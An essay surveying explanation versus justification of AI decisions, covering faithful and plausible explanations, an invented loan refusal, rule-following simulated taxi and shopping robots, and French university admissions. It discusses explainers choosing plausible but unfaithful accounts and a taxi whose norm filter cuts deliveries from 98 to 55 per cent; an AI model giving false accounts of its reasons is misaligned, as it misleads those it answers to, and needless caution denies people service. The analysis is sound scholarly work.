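# Justifying an AI decision to a critic: what explanation standards ask for and where they fail

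## Explaining a decision and justifying it to a critic

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make or guide decisions about people, and those people may want reasons. A critic here is anyone entitled to question a decision and dispute the decision-maker's reasons. Explainable AI research has mostly tried to answer critics by showing how a system arrived at its output. This doesn't establish whether the output was right, which many critics care about at least as much.

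### Three questions for a driver

The difference also appears in human decisions. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, describes a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on a sidewalk, but takes care not to hit other cars or lose control on the turns. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so reaching the hospital quickly had priority over courtesy and traffic law. Langley wants machines that can justify their actions in this way, and he hypothesizes that a system that can explain itself and follow society's norms would need no further abilities to do so.

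A traffic court could ask this driver three questions: what moved him to drive like that, whether it was a good reason, and why the objections don't outweigh it. He thought his friend might die, and danger to a life does count in favour of speed. But red lights protect other people, who can also die, so he has to say why the danger to his friend outweighed the risk to them. His care on the turns is part of that answer because it reduced the risk. If a driver with the same sick passenger ran the lights for the thrill of it, he could give the court the same answers, but his account of what moved him would be false. A driver who did the same to get a sprained ankle treated might be sincere and still be unable to justify running the red lights.

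Philosophers call the consideration that moved a decision-maker a motivating reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, whether or not it moved anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit motivates her, but it gives her no normative reason, as minister, to introduce the tax, even though the tax could still be good policy.

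Mistakes complicate this. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, and that belief explains the killing even though she was faithful. If the driver's friend had only had indigestion, the driver's belief would still explain the drive, but there would have been no emergency to count in its favour. Philosophers disagree about whether he would then have acted wrongly. Some hold that only facts within a person's reach bear on what he ought to do. Others distinguish what he ought to do given all the facts from what he ought to do given what he knew. The same ambiguity arises when a lender relies on a credit file that contains an error. The refusal can be reasonable given the file but wrong given the facts, so it helps if the applicant says which she is complaining about.

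The question about objections needs separate treatment because reasons that lose still count. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use a stock example in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and can save a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise still counts, which is why you feel that you owe your friend an apology. An answer to the critic therefore has to name the losing reasons and explain why they lost. Philosophers disagree about how reasons combine. Reasons are usually described as having weight, but some philosophers think that certain moral reasons, such as that an act would take an innocent life, silence competing reasons altogether.

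Knoks and Slavkovik make this point against reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They argue that there is no real justification for such a system's decisions beyond "it maximized the reward". The standard set-up combines promises, harms and everything else into one number, so a critic can't tell from that number how a promise affected the decision.

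### What the words mean

An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about. A justification is an account of why the decision was right or acceptable under some norm, meaning a rule or standard for what people ought to do, may do or must not do. The driver's defence is both. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish the two for automated decisions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on the social sciences, notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision process. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, makes a comparison with court judgments. The parties expect the judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not to report which neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered during the hearing. Górski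 thinks that technical explanations often give loan applicants something like that report.

Usage is less consistent than these definitions suggest. Lyon and van Berkel (2024) point out in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* that "justification" in AI commonly means a description of the rationale behind each step of an inference, which in ethics would count as explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports another sense, in which a justification says why we should believe that a prediction is correct. This sense concerns accuracy, and a model could predict loan defaults very accurately from facts that a lender should not consider. What needs justifying also varies. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), it is the use of a model for consequential decisions, and the evidence that the model is reliable comes from its overall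 track record. An applicant is usually concerned with one decision, and a good track record does not settle whether that decision was a mistake.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for distinguishing two standards for explanations that earlier researchers had named but often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reflects what the decision depended on. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge, because it can affect whether the defendant goes free.

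Testing whether explanations help people does not show whether they are faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a made-up system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although no highlight has anything to do with how the model works. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly does not work either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The problem is worse for language models. They learn from human writing to produce human-like answers, so the reasons they state for their own outputs are plausible by default, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024).

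Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined tester will always find a case where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg instead ask when a method is faithful enough to be useful, which is still an open question. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations, and devotes part of a doctoral thesis to whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable.

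### Two letters about one loan

An invented case shows how far explaining a decision can differ from justifying it. A bank's scoring model uses an applicant's income, years in her current job and postcode, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 600 or more. Marta scores 580. Her postcode lowered her score by 40 points, so without that deduction she would have scored 620 and got the loan. The bank also has a written policy against lending to people whose debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of their income. Marta earns €2,400 a month and repays €1,100, about 46 per cent. The model never receives the repayment figure, and nobody at the bank looked at it before refusing her.

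Suppose the bank writes that it refused Marta because of her postcode. The letter is faithful, but it does not justify the refusal. The bank might reply that people in her district default more often, but that is at best a reason to believe the prediction. It does not show that the bank is entitled to hold her neighbours' defaults against her. The letter does give Marta material for a complaint. Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can stand in for race or gender, and cites the EU's consumer credit directive, under which lenders should rely on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances.

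Suppose instead that the bank writes to Marta that her repayments are too high. Every figure in the letter is true, the policy is sensible, and the refusal was right under that policy. But the letter is false about why the bank refused her. If Marta believes it, she will pay off her debts and reapply, and with the same income, job tenure and postcode, she will be refused again because of the deduction. Her debt-free neighbours will also keep losing 40 points, and the letter gives nobody a reason to investigate.

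Langley would reject the debt letter because he argues that a reasonable account must give genuine insight into why a system acted, not a plausible rationalisation after the fact. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, claim that a justification needs only normative reasons. Someone who agrees with them still has grounds to object to the debt letter, because it presents a normative reason as the motivating one. The bank could have written honestly that its model had relied on her postcode, that it was withdrawing that ground, and that its lending policy ruled out the loan anyway.

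### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

The bank can write the postcode letter only because its model is so simple. A trained model is a program whose decision rule no person wrote. Developers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and supply records of past cases, such as old loans and whether each borrower repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the formula's outputs closely match the records. A person can read the resulting rule when it has three inputs and a few numbers.

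A modern neural network has many more parameters. It passes its inputs through layers of calculation, each mixing the results of the one before, so the effect of income on the score may depend on age, employment and a hundred other inputs. An engineer can print out every parameter and still not find one that means "too much debt". *Beyond transparency* (2025) calls such algorithms epistemically opaque, meaning that no person or group can know which of the many functions, variables and data produced a given output. Other models are closed because the developer keeps them as a trade secret.

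One remedy is a model that is readable by design, whose own rule serves as the explanation. Górski's example is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Following it takes some expertise, but every step is visible. The alternative is to keep the opaque model and generate a post-hoc explanation in a separate step after the decision, usually from a simpler approximation of the model. Babic and colleagues favour readable models where developers can build them, but add that for images, free text or health records, a simple model that performs as well as an opaque one is hard to find and may not exist.

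Designing a model to be readable should make it easier to explain faithfully, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that the explanations are faithful. Researchers once treated attention, a mechanism by which language models weight different words, as a built-in explanation, but later tests cast doubt on that. Readability also doesn't make a decision defensible, since a critic can read Marta's scoring model and still object to its postcode deduction.

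### Who asks, and who answers

Different critics want different things from an answer. Marta, the person affected, has to decide whether to accept the refusal, fight it or change something. A court tests the reasons against the law. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) observes that courts demand reasons from public agencies and also have to give reasons for their own rulings. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions and find the postcode pattern that no single applicant could see. A user, such as a loan officer or a benefits official, needs to know when to rely on the system. Górski recounts that authorities in the Dutch childcare benefits cases followed opaque risk scores, which contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and had no further insight to offer.

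Górski doubts that one explanation can serve all these people. Much of the existing technology serves developers looking for faults and works poorly for others. Lawyers shown text with the most influential fragments marked were unsure what to make of it, since they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

The party explaining a decision is usually also the one being criticized for it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a mismatch of incentives in which the person asking wants to understand the decision process, while an explainer that aims at plausibility is trying to persuade her that the decision was correct. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) assumes an explainer who wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest. Many different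 explanations can fit the same decision, so this explainer can choose among them. The debt letter is a crude example, and a reasonable-sounding letter like it can discourage the recipient from asking more questions.

Secrecy adds to the imbalance. In Loomis, an American case about COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending, the courts accepted that the algorithm could stay unexplained because it was proprietary and the decision had a separate rationale. Górski thinks source code and parameter values would be of little use to a loan applicant anyway until someone related them to her circumstances. That seems true of Marta but not of an auditor, who could use them.

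All of this matters for contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision and getting it overturned. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that relying on contestation leaves the person affected to detect the error. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) want that person to also receive the norms and values behind the system's use, set out with arguments on several sides and open to challenge. They also insist that institutions, not the individuals subject to them, should be responsible for checking that decisions are legitimate. Whether the individual or the institution does the checking, it depends on what the decision-maker kept. Nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) puts it, and even a complete record creates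 no right to contest the decision and no procedure for doing so.

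## A simulated taxi that justifies breaking its rules

Langley wants machines to record the options they consider while deciding, and why they prefer one, so that they can answer critics later. When someone asks about a decision, the machine would retrieve the relevant parts of its record and put them into words, with no more detail than the answer needs. In Langley's terms, a system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, which includes recognizing that norms can conflict and that it sometimes has to break one to keep another. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

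Langley rejects after-the-fact rationalisations, so he concludes that the machine must make its decisions in a way people can follow. This rules out opaque decision rules learned from large training sets.

Langley wants experiments to test his hypothesis that the first two kinds of agency are enough for the third, although it may look like a matter of definition. The hypothesis depends on norms being so much like goals that a program can report which norms it followed in the same way it reports which goals it pursued. If norms need richer explanations than goals do, the hypothesis fails. He suggests building the two abilities separately, combining them in one system and checking whether its justifications are acceptable.

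In *Normative Narrator* (2026), Neufeld and van Berkel built a system small enough to check these ideas against. It drives a taxi around a simulated maze and may refuse to take a passenger to her destination during a hurricane.

### Norms, counts and a ranking

The taxi earns a reward for delivering passengers correctly. It learns by trial and error to estimate how much long-run reward will follow each move in each situation. On its own, it takes the move with the highest estimate. Neufeld and van Berkel pair it with a second program, the normative narrator, which uses logical deduction from rules that people wrote and does not learn.

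Some of the rules are definitions. A hurricane counts as an emergency. The shelter counts as a safe place, and so does home, unless there is a risk of flooding. Other rules impose duties. With a passenger on board, the taxi must be at the destination, and in an emergency it must be at a safe place. It can't get to either instantly, so each duty has a fallback that requires the taxi to head there while it is somewhere else. Logicians call a duty that applies when another duty is violated a contrary-to-duty obligation. The two duties about the destination serve a value that Neufeld and van Berkel call Duty, and the two about emergencies serve Safety, which they rank higher. Another rule permits the taxi to be somewhere other than the destination in an emergency.

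Before every move, the narrator works out what would be true after each available move and which obligations and prohibitions would then apply. It adds up the obligations each move would leave unmet and the prohibitions it would breach. A filter passes on only the moves with the lowest total, and the taxi has to choose among these. If several moves remain and they all break some norm, an optional last step compares the values behind the broken norms and removes the moves that go against the more important value.

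### West instead of east

In the worked example there is a hurricane, and a passenger asks the taxi to head east, toward a hotel. It heads west, toward the shelter, and she demands an explanation. Neufeld and van Berkel left the permission out of this example so that the duties would conflict. Neither move gets the taxi to the shelter or the destination straight away, so the four duties come out like this:

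| Duty | Value | Going west | Going east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | Safety | broken | broken |
| Head toward a safe place | Safety | kept | broken |
| Be at the destination | Duty | broken | broken |
| Head toward the destination | Duty | broken | kept |

East, north and west each break three norms, so counting violations can't decide between them. The ranking of values can, because it puts Safety above Duty. East and north serve Duty at the expense of Safety, while west goes against Duty, so west is the only move left.

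Putting the permission back would change the justification but not the route. The taxi would have no duty to be at the destination during the hurricane, and so no duty to head there. Driving west would break one norm, because the taxi isn't at the shelter yet, and driving east would break two. The filter would choose west by counting alone, and the justification would be that the taxi owed the passenger no trip to the hotel in a hurricane, rather than that safety outweighed what it owed her. *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2024) gives a simpler example of such an exception, in which a driver who must keep to the right may still overtake on the left. The passenger has less to complain about if she had no claim than if her claim lost to a weightier one, in which case she may still deserve an apology, like the friend left waiting at dinner during the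 rescue of the drowning child.

The decision also depends on the narrator counting broken norms before it compares values. Suppose the designer adds another norm under Duty, that a taxi must follow its passenger's directions, and changes nothing else. West now breaks four norms and east still breaks three. The filter removes west before the narrator compares values, so the taxi drives away from the shelter even though its designer ranked Safety first. A critic who wants to challenge such a decision therefore needs to see the whole list of norms, including how finely the designer divided them.

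### What the rules cost passengers

Neufeld and van Berkel trained a taxi for two million steps and compared its behaviour over 100 episodes with and without the narrator. All figures except the deliveries are average violations per episode.

| | Passengers delivered | Not at a safe place | Not heading for safety | Not at the destination | Not heading for the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
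| Without the narrator | 98% | 10.01 | 6.97 | 2.66 | 0.39 |
| With the narrator | 55% | 7.98 | 0.0 | 6.24 | 0.0 |

With the narrator, the taxi always headed where the norms required, and total violations fell from about 20 per episode to about 14. But it delivered only 55 per cent of passengers, down from 98 per cent. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that the taxi sometimes waited so long at a safe place that it ran out of time to pick up or drop off the passenger.

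The taxi reached 98 per cent partly by ignoring hurricanes, so the figure does not simply show better service. Still, a regulator might well object to rules under which almost half the passengers never arrive. The narrator's explanations would not help much with this objection because each one covers a single move. Every detour could have a good justification even if the rules as a whole were too cautious. The regulator would need the totals to see this, much as an auditor needs thousands of loan decisions to find a pattern.

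### How the taxi answers its passenger

The taxi's answer follows a structure proposed by the philosopher Ralph Johnson. He thinks that an argument meant to persuade people in a controversy typically needs both an illative core, which gives the reasons for the conclusion, and a dialectical tier, which deals with objections and rival positions. If the taxi gave only its reasons for going west, it would not address the passenger's reason for going east.

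For each possible move, the illative part of the taxi's answer lists the facts, such as that the move leads toward safety, then what those facts count as, which duties apply and how many norms the move breaks. The dialectical part contains a trace, a tree of short sentences leading from each duty back to the facts that triggered it. The taxi was heading for the shelter, which it had to do because a hurricane is an emergency, so it had to be safe, and it was not safe yet. The trace also includes the facts that support the passenger's complaint, which are that the taxi had a passenger, was not at her destination and was not heading there. The answer then compares the values. Moving east serves Duty but goes against Safety, which ranks higher, so the taxi should avoid east.

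*The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (Johnson, 2002) proposes three tests for this part of an argument: whether it states objections accurately, answers them adequately and deals with the right ones. The taxi does well on accuracy, since it admits outright that it broke a duty. It does worse at dealing with the right objections because it can only deal with those its rules can express. The passenger might object that the hotel is a solid building and would be safe. But only the shelter and a home without flood risk count as safe places under the rules, so the comparison ignores how solid the hotel is.

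Govier, another argumentation theorist, objected that Johnson's proposal leads to an infinite regress, because a reply to an objection is itself an argument that needs replies to further objections. Johnson answered partly that he meant the requirement only for model arguments. A closed set of norms can also stop the regress. Van Berkel and Straßer require an answer to "why this, despite that?" to meet every objection that the norms, facts and constraints can generate. They prove that, for obligations that hold however conflicts between norms are resolved, each objection has a reply that uses only facts and constraints and that nothing in the system can attack. This stops the regress only because the system excludes objections like the one about the hotel.

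Neufeld and van Berkel's taxi also bears on Langley's hypothesis, though they did not set out to test it. The taxi can answer the passenger only with a ranking of values and a way of reporting comparisons. Langley could reply that a good explainable agent compares its options anyway. The taxi is weak evidence against him at most, because he did foresee that the better justifications would have to cover trade-offs between norms.

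In a footnote to *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus*, Johnson (2007) adds a further requirement, that the reasons a person gives in an argument have to be the reasons she has. Johnson thinks this differs from turning down an invitation, where someone may politely give a reason that isn't the real one and everyone understands this. A critic of the taxi can also ask that the reasons given for its decision be the real ones.

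### Whether the norms caused the move

In the hurricane example, the taxi comes close to meeting Johnson's requirement. The narrator derived the duties before the taxi moved, the filter and the ranking left west as the only option, and the trace records that derivation. West might also have had the highest estimated reward, in which case the taxi would have gone there even without the norms. But the norms were enough to determine the move, and the passenger can rely on the trace to show that.

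She can rely on it less when several moves are permissible. On a clear day an empty taxi has no duties under these rules, so no move breaks a norm and the filter passes them all. The taxi then goes north because north has the highest estimated reward. If someone waiting to the south asked why it didn't come her way, she would be told that north broke no norms, which is equally true of south. The same happens in a storm if two moves lead toward the shelter. The narrator uses only the situation and the move, not the taxi's learned estimates, so it would give the same explanation for a taxi that chose among the permissible moves at random. The trace is therefore good evidence that a move was permissible, but it identifies the motivating reason only when the norms permit a single move.

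The evidence is weaker still in the narrator's other mode, where the norms act only as penalties during training. The taxi can make any move, and the narrator adds a fixed penalty to its reward whenever it picks one outside the permissible set. The penalty is the same whichever norm the taxi broke, and it goes into the same total as the reward for delivering passengers. If the operator later runs the taxi without the filter, its moves are not checked against the norms. The operator can still get a neat trace for any move, but only as a post-hoc explanation. The trace would look the same whether the taxi went west because of past penalties or because passengers often wait there. Knoks and Slavkovik complain about this situation, in which the only real answer is that the move maximized the reward. Combining the penalties with the filter avoids the worst of this, and Neufeld and van Berkel report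 that it can also improve performance considerably.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an earlier design of Neufeld's that keeps the norms separate from the task even in the learned part. The agent learns one estimate of future reward and another of future violations. It then picks the best move for its task among those whose expected violations stay below a limit. A critic could at least learn that the agent expected two violations on one route and five on another, but not which norms it expected to break. Neufeld and van Berkel leave for future work the case of an agent that learns to break a norm now to avoid breaking more of them later. A trace that covers one move would show the violation but not the reason for it, so estimates of future violations would help.

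The wording of the trace can also mislead. Someone writes each sentence in advance and attaches it to a rule, and the program prints the sentence when it uses the rule. The program's logic doesn't depend on the sentence, so a badly worded one could misdescribe the rule without affecting where the taxi goes.

### A shopping robot that learns nothing

One way to close the gap between what a machine was permitted to do and why it did it is to let the rules determine the whole plan. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) built a simulated robot that works this way, aiming to meet Langley's definition of justified agency. The robot goes to a store that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. Its owner wants both, but it has enough money for only one. It has two rules, written in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually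 be true. It must never leave the store holding something it hasn't bought, and it must leave holding as many things as possible.

The rule against stealing has the higher priority, and no success with the other rule can make up for breaking it. Ranking comes before counting here, the reverse of the taxi's procedure, so splitting the shopping rule into ten smaller ones would not let them override the ban on theft. The robot works out which course of action has the least serious violations, then buys the glasses and leaves.

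When the owner asks why the robot did something, the program first checks whether her question has a false premise, such as asking why the robot hadn't bought anything when it had. It then checks whether the robot could have acted differently. If so, it constructs an alternative and compares the rule violations with those in what the robot actually did. If she asks why it didn't leave with everything, the robot answers that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. If she asks for details, it explains that it would have left without paying for the glasses, which is worse than leaving the watch behind.

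The robot gives a more unusual answer when asked why it bought the glasses. It says it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and if pressed, it describes buying the watch instead. The robot can't identify what in the planning program led it to choose the glasses, but it doesn't invent a reason. The taxi would be more honest if it answered questions about equally permissible moves in the same way.

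Kasenberg and colleagues had 89 people read and rate transcripts of the robot's answers. Some transcripts had the full answers. Others had vague ones, which mentioned more important rules without naming them, or literal ones, which quoted the rules in stilted near-logic. People who read the full answers gave higher ratings for understanding what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also trusted its ability to obey norms more than readers of the literal answers did. The difference in trust between the full and vague answers was not quite statistically significant (p = .060), although Kasenberg and colleagues count their hypothesis about trust as confirmed. Participants rated their own understanding, which measures plausibility. Asking them to predict what the robot would do next would have tested their understanding better.

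There are other grounds here for thinking the answers are faithful, because the robot actually plans by these rules and the program builds its sentences from the formulas themselves. But the robot has to know in advance exactly what each action will do, and its language program can handle only simple kinds of rule. Kasenberg and colleagues note that chance events would complicate matters, since the robot would have to consider many alternative courses and might have to explain bad luck.

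### A delivery robot that learns its reasons

In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) objects that Neufeld's approach commits the machine to the family of moral theories that judge actions by rules. Dargasz instead proposes a machine that learns which facts are reasons for what, and which reasons take priority. The test case is a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can also knock people off the bridge by colliding with them.

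The robot can start out with no rule about drowning people and drive straight past one. A "moral judge" then sends it a correction that gives the duty it neglected and the fact that gave rise to the duty. The robot stores these as a rule: if someone is in the water, rescue them. It may learn another rule against pushing people off the bridge. If it can't obey both and has no ranking for them, it picks one at random. If it picks the bridge rule and the judge disagrees, it ranks the rescue rule higher and applies that ranking whenever the two conflict again.

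These reasons do control what the robot does. To enforce a prohibition, it filters out risky moves, much as the taxi does. To carry out a duty such as a rescue, it hands control to a neural network trained for that duty, which chooses every move until the duty no longer applies. So "someone was drowning" correctly explains why the robot abandoned its delivery, but not why it took a particular route to the water. When the robot chooses between rules at random, it can name the reason it acted on, but it acted on that reason rather than the other only by chance.

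Dargasz claims that an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it, and that the robot's actions meet this condition once it has learned to reason soundly. The claim depends mostly on whether the robot's reasoning is sound. In one example, the robot learns to put the rescue first and pushes a bystander off the bridge to get to the drowning person, which Dargasz considers arguably sound. Many people would disagree, and the robot could tell them only that its judge ranked the rules that way. In the experiments, the judge is a program with fixed rules, so someone still chose the norms that the robot learned.

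### Where the norms come from

Whoever sets up the taxi chooses its norms and ranks Safety above Duty. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that researchers in this area typically stipulate that certain norms are moral, then count behaviour as moral if it complies with them. This provides a clear test of compliance but no answer to a critic who accepts that the taxi followed its rules and thinks the rules are wrong.

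Knoks and Slavkovik also offer a partial defence. Philosophers generally separate why an action was right from why some fact is a reason at all. Someone can explain that donating to Doctors Without Borders is right because people are dying. Explaining why that is a reason to donate takes a substantive moral theory, which might be based on the consequences of not donating or on respect for human dignity. The first explanation works with either theory. Similarly, the taxi can explain why it went west without a theory of why safety matters, although someone, not necessarily the taxi, must be able to defend the rules.

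That defence is easier if the norms have a traceable origin. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, work with a robot that helps an elderly person, for example by reminding them to take medicine or notifying an overseer if they refuse it. Ethicists compared pairs of actions in cases where they agreed about which action was preferable and which duties were at stake. A learning program then derived the robot's principle for choosing between actions by finding thresholds that reproduce all their judgments. Liao and colleagues add a formal system of arguments to show why the robot accepted one action and rejected the others. A relative who thinks the robot gives too little weight to the patient's autonomy could ask which cases produced the threshold and dispute those. Agreement among ethicists doesn't prove the principle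 right, but the cases give the relative more to dispute than a designer's bare ranking would.

Another approach lets users change the norms. A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), describes how the shopping robot's owner can ask what it would have done under different rules, so a critic can quickly find out which norm made the difference. She can also impose a new rule by stating it. If she tells the robot after the trip that it must not leave the store, it adds the rule and lists its earlier departure as a violation. New rules automatically outrank old ones, and users don't have to give a reason for them. Kasenberg and colleagues recognize that malicious users could exploit this and suggest that designers might make some moral norms impossible to remove.

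The taxi's fixed ranking of norms would be too rigid even if the norms came from better sources. Langley listed norms whose importance varies with the situation as an unsolved problem. Knoks and Slavkovik criticize another system for putting its values in one fixed order, arguing that a promise can matter less than a child's welfare in one situation and more in another. If the taxi's passenger had a ruptured appendix, like the friend in Langley's example, and her destination were a hospital to the east, the taxi would still take her west to the shelter, and its trace would contain the same reasons. The designer could add an exception for medical emergencies, but would have to anticipate the need before the hurricane.

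## University admissions in France and reasons that applicants can accept

The taxi's passenger could understand every rule behind the detour and still think the rules wrong. For Tajouri and colleagues, the passenger would then have an explanation of the decision but not a justification. They hold that a decision-maker must justify a decision in the eyes of the people who receive it. They apply this standard to French universities, which must give rejected applicants reasons on request.

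### What the standard takes from Habermas and Perelman

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a speaker who tells someone something claims that it is true, that it is right by norms they share, and that she means it. The listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker must be ready to defend them with reasons. Ideally, he thought, people settle such challenges by discussing them impartially and looking for the best argument. When the bank tells Marta that it refused her because of her repayments, the figure is true and the policy may well be fair, but the bank cannot defend the claim that it is sincere.

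Chaïm Perelman, a Belgian legal theorist, studied how arguments win over an audience. He thought that no argument about what to do is binding in itself. Such an argument has to suit the needs and expectations of its audience, and it succeeds if the audience comes to agree.

Tajouri and colleagues build their test from the ideas of explanation and justification. An explanation succeeds when the recipient finds it intelligible, relevant and in line with what she expects. A justification succeeds when she finds the decision legitimate, meaning that she can endorse the reasons after thinking them over, even though the decision went against her. Other researchers require a justification to measure the decision against an outside norm, such as a law. Tajouri and colleagues think that a justification can do without one, but that whoever gives it must seek the recipient's agreement.

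They then describe four kinds of account, each of which can serve as an explanation or as a justification:

| Model | As an explanation, it reports | As a justification, it appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | how the system works | scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | the norms its designers followed | norms that the decision complies with |
| Expressive | the motives and values its designers built in | values the recipient recognizes as her own |
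| Communicative | what the recipient still wants to understand, through dialogue | the arguments that persuade her in discussion |

The justification in the norm-oriented row can cite a norm that didn't influence any of the system's designers. Tajouri and colleagues think such a justification can even be more powerful, if the recipient cares more about that norm than about the one the designers followed.

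### How applicants get a place

Until 2017, French school leavers ranked up to 24 choices on a national platform called Admission Post-Bac. When popular courses had too many candidates of equal merit, universities often drew lots. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025) reports that 92 bachelor's programmes did so in 2017. That December the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that the practice had no legal basis.

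A lottery at least has a simple and faithful explanation, which is that the applicant wasn't drawn. It involves no judgement of her that she could dispute. Since 2018, courses have instead selected among applicants through a new platform, Parcoursup. A refusal now implies that other applicants' files were better, and she can ask why.

Applicants list up to ten choices without ranking them. Each course ranks its applicants, and the platform sends offers to those at the top of each list. Anyone with several offers keeps one and gives up the rest, and those places go to the next applicants on each list. The procedure derives from one that Gale and Shapley published in 1962, which they designed so that no applicant and course would both prefer each other to their own matches.

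The national algorithm therefore plays little part in deciding who is good enough. A review commission for each course does that by setting detailed criteria and assessing the files. Some universities select by hand and others use their own algorithms. *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018) objected early on that these local rules could stay confidential even though the national code was public.

A record 1,046,000 people applied through Parcoursup in 2026, according to LaLIST's *Rapport : Parcoursup 2026* (2026). *France promises to replace its university admissions after riots* (Adamson and Corbet, 2026) reports that in October of that year, after weeks of mass protests over education and living costs, the government promised to change the platform substantially in 2027 and replace it in 2028.

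### What a refused applicant learns

Before applying, people can see the knowledge and skills expected for a course and the general criteria it uses. After a refusal, they can ask for the criteria and methods the commission applied to their file and for the "pedagogical reasons" behind the decision. According to slides published by the parents' association Apel (2023), they have one month to ask and, for public courses, two months to go to an administrative court.

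The same law exempts universities from the ordinary duty of French public bodies to disclose the rules of their algorithms. A national students' union challenged this exemption, and the Constitutional Council (2020) largely upheld it in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*. The Council accepted that secrecy protects the independence of the teachers who assess the files. It also relied on the rule that commissions may not decide on an algorithm's output alone. But it ruled that once admissions are over, each institution must publish the criteria it used and say how far it relied on an algorithm. A 2021 decree added this reporting requirement to the education code, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale.

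Published criteria can still misdescribe how a commission reads files. Courses now publish percentage weights for their criteria, such as 20 per cent for an applicant's attitude and conduct. Olivier Ertzscheid, who sits on the commission for a communication course, objects in Le Monde's *Quels sont les critères de sélection de Parcoursup* (2023) that qualitative criteria emerge from the whole file, so percentages make no sense. If he is right about his own commission, its percentages are plausible but don't faithfully describe how it judges applicants.

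Individual answers are no more informative. A single department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests in a short period, and Tajouri and colleagues find that applicants very often get standard replies, some generated automatically. Master's courses use a separate platform, Mon Master. The Université de Lorraine's *Liste des motifs de refus* (2023) lists the six reasons for refusal permitted on it. One is that the applicant's level is insufficient given the course's prerequisites, the other applications and the number of places. An applicant who lacks the prerequisites and an excellent one who narrowly missed the last place would both be given this same reason. The university's own application system also had an "other" option that required precise reasons, but the national platform doesn't accept it.

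Some of the reasons given to applicants are false. Tajouri and colleagues draw on *Contester Parcoursup* (2024), a book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie about people who contest their refusals. According to the book, regulations forbid master's courses to select by grades, but the director of one law programme said that selection is based on grades in practice. The platform then records a refused applicant's level as "satisfactory", while those admitted were "excellent". One woman with a good record applied for a master's in notarial law and felt that the course had ignored her career plan and her internships. If the course selected by grades, she was right, but she could not have learned this from the official reason.

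Tajouri and colleagues conclude that French universities mostly fail to justify their refusals:

- The ministry describes its matching algorithm and offers technical help. Applicants wanted advice on where to apply, so they don't regard this even as an explanation.
- The ministry says that the platform complies with the law. This can explain which norms its designers followed, but it doesn't work as a justification, because applicants are complaining that good students didn't get the courses they deserved.
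- The ministry presents the algorithm as an efficient way of matching applicants to places. Families reply that the process is dehumanized and that everyone hides behind the algorithm.
- Applicants want to discuss the decision with someone who runs the course. They rarely can, so the system provides no communicative explanation or justification at all.

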